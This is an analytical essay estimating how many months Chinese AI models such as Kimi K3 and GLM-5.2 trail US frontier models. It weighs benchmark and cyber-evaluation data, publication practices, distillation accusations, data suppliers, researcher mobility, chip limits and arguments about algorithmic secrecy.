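In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who thought it could narrow China's gap with the US to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

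In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

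*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test, found that K3 was also significantly weaker at computer security than the newest leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had earlier reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on 70 short security tasks and by almost seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. The lags were longest on tasks that require an agent to plan and persist, although the institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. For most of 2025, it had measured lags of six to ten months.

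| Measurer | Model or group | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI, security only | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, security only | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| scaling01, Epoch's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
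| scaling01, Artificial Analysis' index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. A small difference in scores can hide a long lag if the test is nearly solved. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only three percentage points on a mathematics exam, where both scored close to 100%, but by 33 points on abstract reasoning.

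The gap also jumps whenever someone releases a model. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By the end of November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65. If the two scores are comparable, the gap grew from three points to ten in about a month, though Moonshot's model had not changed.

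All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The follower may take longer than that to reach the leader's current level. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after its announcement in April. Companies also use models internally before they announce them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too low because the leaders hold back some of their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

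Six months is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for general ability in the first half of 2026.

### What six months is worth

The lengths of the tasks that leading models can complete double about every 3.6 months, by METR's estimate. A follower that trails by *m* months can then manage tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(*m* / 3.6)

A six-month lag shortens the tasks a model can do by a factor of about 3.2. If the best public model can do tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, a model six months behind can do tasks that take about eight and a half hours. The factor is about 2.2 for a four-month lag and 4.7 for an eight-month lag.

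A constant lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In March 2025 METR put the doubling time at about seven months, so a six-month lag meant a factor of only 1.8 at the time. Chinese companies could have stayed the same number of months behind since then while falling further behind in what their models can do.

The conversion assumes that followers lag as much on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, as on the tests used for the six-month estimate. They may lag more on METR's tasks, because the longest ones need the kind of sustained work on which GLM-5.2 did worse.

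### Papers

The leading American laboratories publish much less about their best models than they used to. OpenAI left the training method out of its GPT-4 report. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, long known for its papers, had tightened its internal review and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

Such an embargo is about as long as the measured lag. A rival that waited for the paper would still have to build the system and train a model, which would put it well over six months behind. Companies that trail by four to six months must be learning about the newest methods some other way or finding them independently.

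Chinese laboratories publish more than American ones, and they learn from one another's papers. Keller Jordan and others developed the Muon optimizer in 2024 for the same public speedrun that researchers later used to test agents. In February 2025, Moonshot published a way to use Muon for large models. It then trained Kimi K2 with a more stable version and reported that the loss never spiked, as it had when Meta trained OPT-175B. Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5, which it released in the same month as K2, so a method from a contest for very small models had reached two of China's best laboratories in less than a year. American companies can read the same papers and use these methods too, though they publish few of their own.

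In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

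The draft would therefore not affect existing papers and weights. Its effect on new ones depends on whether officials treat the first publication of a method as an export. If they do, American laboratories could lose a source of free research. Otherwise, a company could put a method outside the controls by publishing it.

### Learning from a rival's outputs

American companies say their Chinese rivals have relied heavily on distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

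More accusations followed in the autumn. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Chinese companies, lists a move by three American security agencies, new complaints from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its measures against distillation.

According to 佘, Moonshot replied that K3 improved mainly because of the company's own work on the model's architecture, and that it did not copy existing models by distillation. The innovations 佘 credits include a version of Muon and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each word to the others. Moonshot had published both before K3 came out. This supports the claim that the architecture is its own, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a company can design its own architecture and still train the model on a rival's answers.

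Distillation can pass on the skills that show in a model's answers, such as how to lay out a proof or recover from an error while using a tool. The follower can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation. The answers don't contain the developer's training data, code or records of failed experiments, or the full reasoning if the developer hides it, as OpenAI did with o1. A laboratory that learned only this way could get close to its rival on the tasks it had asked about and still not know how to build the next model.

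It is hard to tell from Anthropic's numbers how much the exchanges contributed to any company's progress. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into six small models, so its 150,000 exchanges could have helped, but they would be a modest part of a large model's training. MiniMax's 13 million could matter much more. The value also depends on what the companies asked and how many of the answers they used.

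What happened after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation does not settle whether Chinese companies had depended on it. 佘 describes two quiet months for Chinese models, which many people took as confirmation that the companies had, but two months is a normal interval between major models. K3.1 Pro then appeared and came close to the leaders. 佘 takes this as a clear counterexample, although Moonshot could have trained the model on outputs it had collected earlier. A better test would be a new Chinese model whose developer had gathered all its data after the defences went up, if anyone outside the company could verify that.

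Followers might also catch up quickly for other reasons. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since about autumn 2025, when the analyst suspects large-scale distillation began. But scaling01 doesn't consider the timing good evidence of distillation. The index tests well-known skills that suit reinforcement learning, and a follower knows which directions have already worked.

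### Data suppliers and travelling researchers

Laboratories also buy know-how in the form of training data. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor have each sold data, or the labour of the people who write it, to several leading American companies. A supplier learns which problems are hard enough to be useful and how a customer wants the answers graded. It can then offer something similar to the next customer without sharing the first customer's files.

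AI developers seem to worry that a shared supplier could expose their work to rivals. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and that rival developers were worried about revealing their research priorities to Meta. That month, Business Insider found that Scale had kept material from clients' confidential projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. These reports don't show how much any laboratory gained. Because they mostly concern American customers, shared suppliers may better explain why American companies stay so close to one another than how Chinese companies keep up with them.

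Governments have made it harder for researchers to move. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees were required to hand in their passports. In September 2025, the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

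The two policies could have opposite effects on the gap. The Chinese one keeps know-how from leaving China, while the American one may encourage some foreign graduates to take their training home. Neither policy is likely to explain much of the present lag, since most of DeepSeek's researchers had never been affiliated with a foreign institution.

### Chips

A follower that knows how to build a model still needs the chips to train it. The US restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on these chips and had never been money.

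Epoch AI's data suggests that a follower can match a leader's earlier model with far less computing. The table behind Epoch's estimate puts the training of GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, six months of ordinary progress would explain only about a 1.7-fold reduction.

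The rest of the saving could come from Moonshot's own methods, from distillation or from training aimed at public tests. Some of the saving may not be real, because Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. But even if GPT-5 needed only half as much computing as Epoch thinks, K2.5 still needed much less. A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes if it can find out what they were.

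Chips matter more to a company that wants to go first, because it needs them to test ideas that nobody has tried. The same chips have to serve its customers. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers consumed most of his team's computing, whereas OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research on the next generation. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

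Lag estimates also leave out how much computing power a model uses to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. scaling01 points out that if two countries had equally good models, the one that could run far more copies would have more capacity. This will matter more as laboratories use agents for research, because a laboratory with more chips can run more agents.

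### Do algorithmic secrets protect a lead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, that American laboratories would be years ahead if they could keep their next discoveries secret. Public methods had carried the field that far, but the leading laboratories had stopped publishing and were running short of new text to train on. He thought the next advances would depend on private discoveries, especially about reinforcement learning, and expected these to be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He also warned that, with their security at the time, the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

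Liang took the opposite view a month later. He told a Chinese interviewer that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting value was its team, which accumulated know-how as it worked.

Aschenbrenner was right about the direction of research, since reinforcement learning became central within a few months. But no public measurement has shown a lead of years. OpenAI withheld the method behind o1, the kind of secret he had in mind, yet DeepSeek matched the results in four months. If secrets were worth as much as a cluster 10 times larger, a company without them should need more computing to reach the same level, but Moonshot apparently needed much less.

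A short lag doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's argument, because his forecast of a long lead depended on much better security. The laboratories may never have achieved that, so a short lag could mean that their secrets leaked. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek or Moonshot used stolen research, but successful espionage might leave no public evidence. Moonshot also reached OpenAI's earlier level months later, when some of OpenAI's methods may have been public or easy to guess.

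The two sides may also mean different kinds of secret. A single large idea, such as rewarding correct final answers, is hard to protect because a rival that has seen it work can look for it. Hundreds of small findings about data and settings are harder to take all at once, and a follower without them has to repeat many of the experiments. A shortage of chips slows those experiments, so in that case knowledge and chips aren't really separate limits.

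The next year may provide better evidence. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and pointed to export controls, China's own chip industry and the crackdown on distillation. EconoTimes reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) that K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model within 93 days, but it also expects American limits on computing to delay the next models from Z.ai and Moonshot. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether secrecy, chip limits or restrictions on using rivals' outputs caused it, because all three tightened at about the same time.
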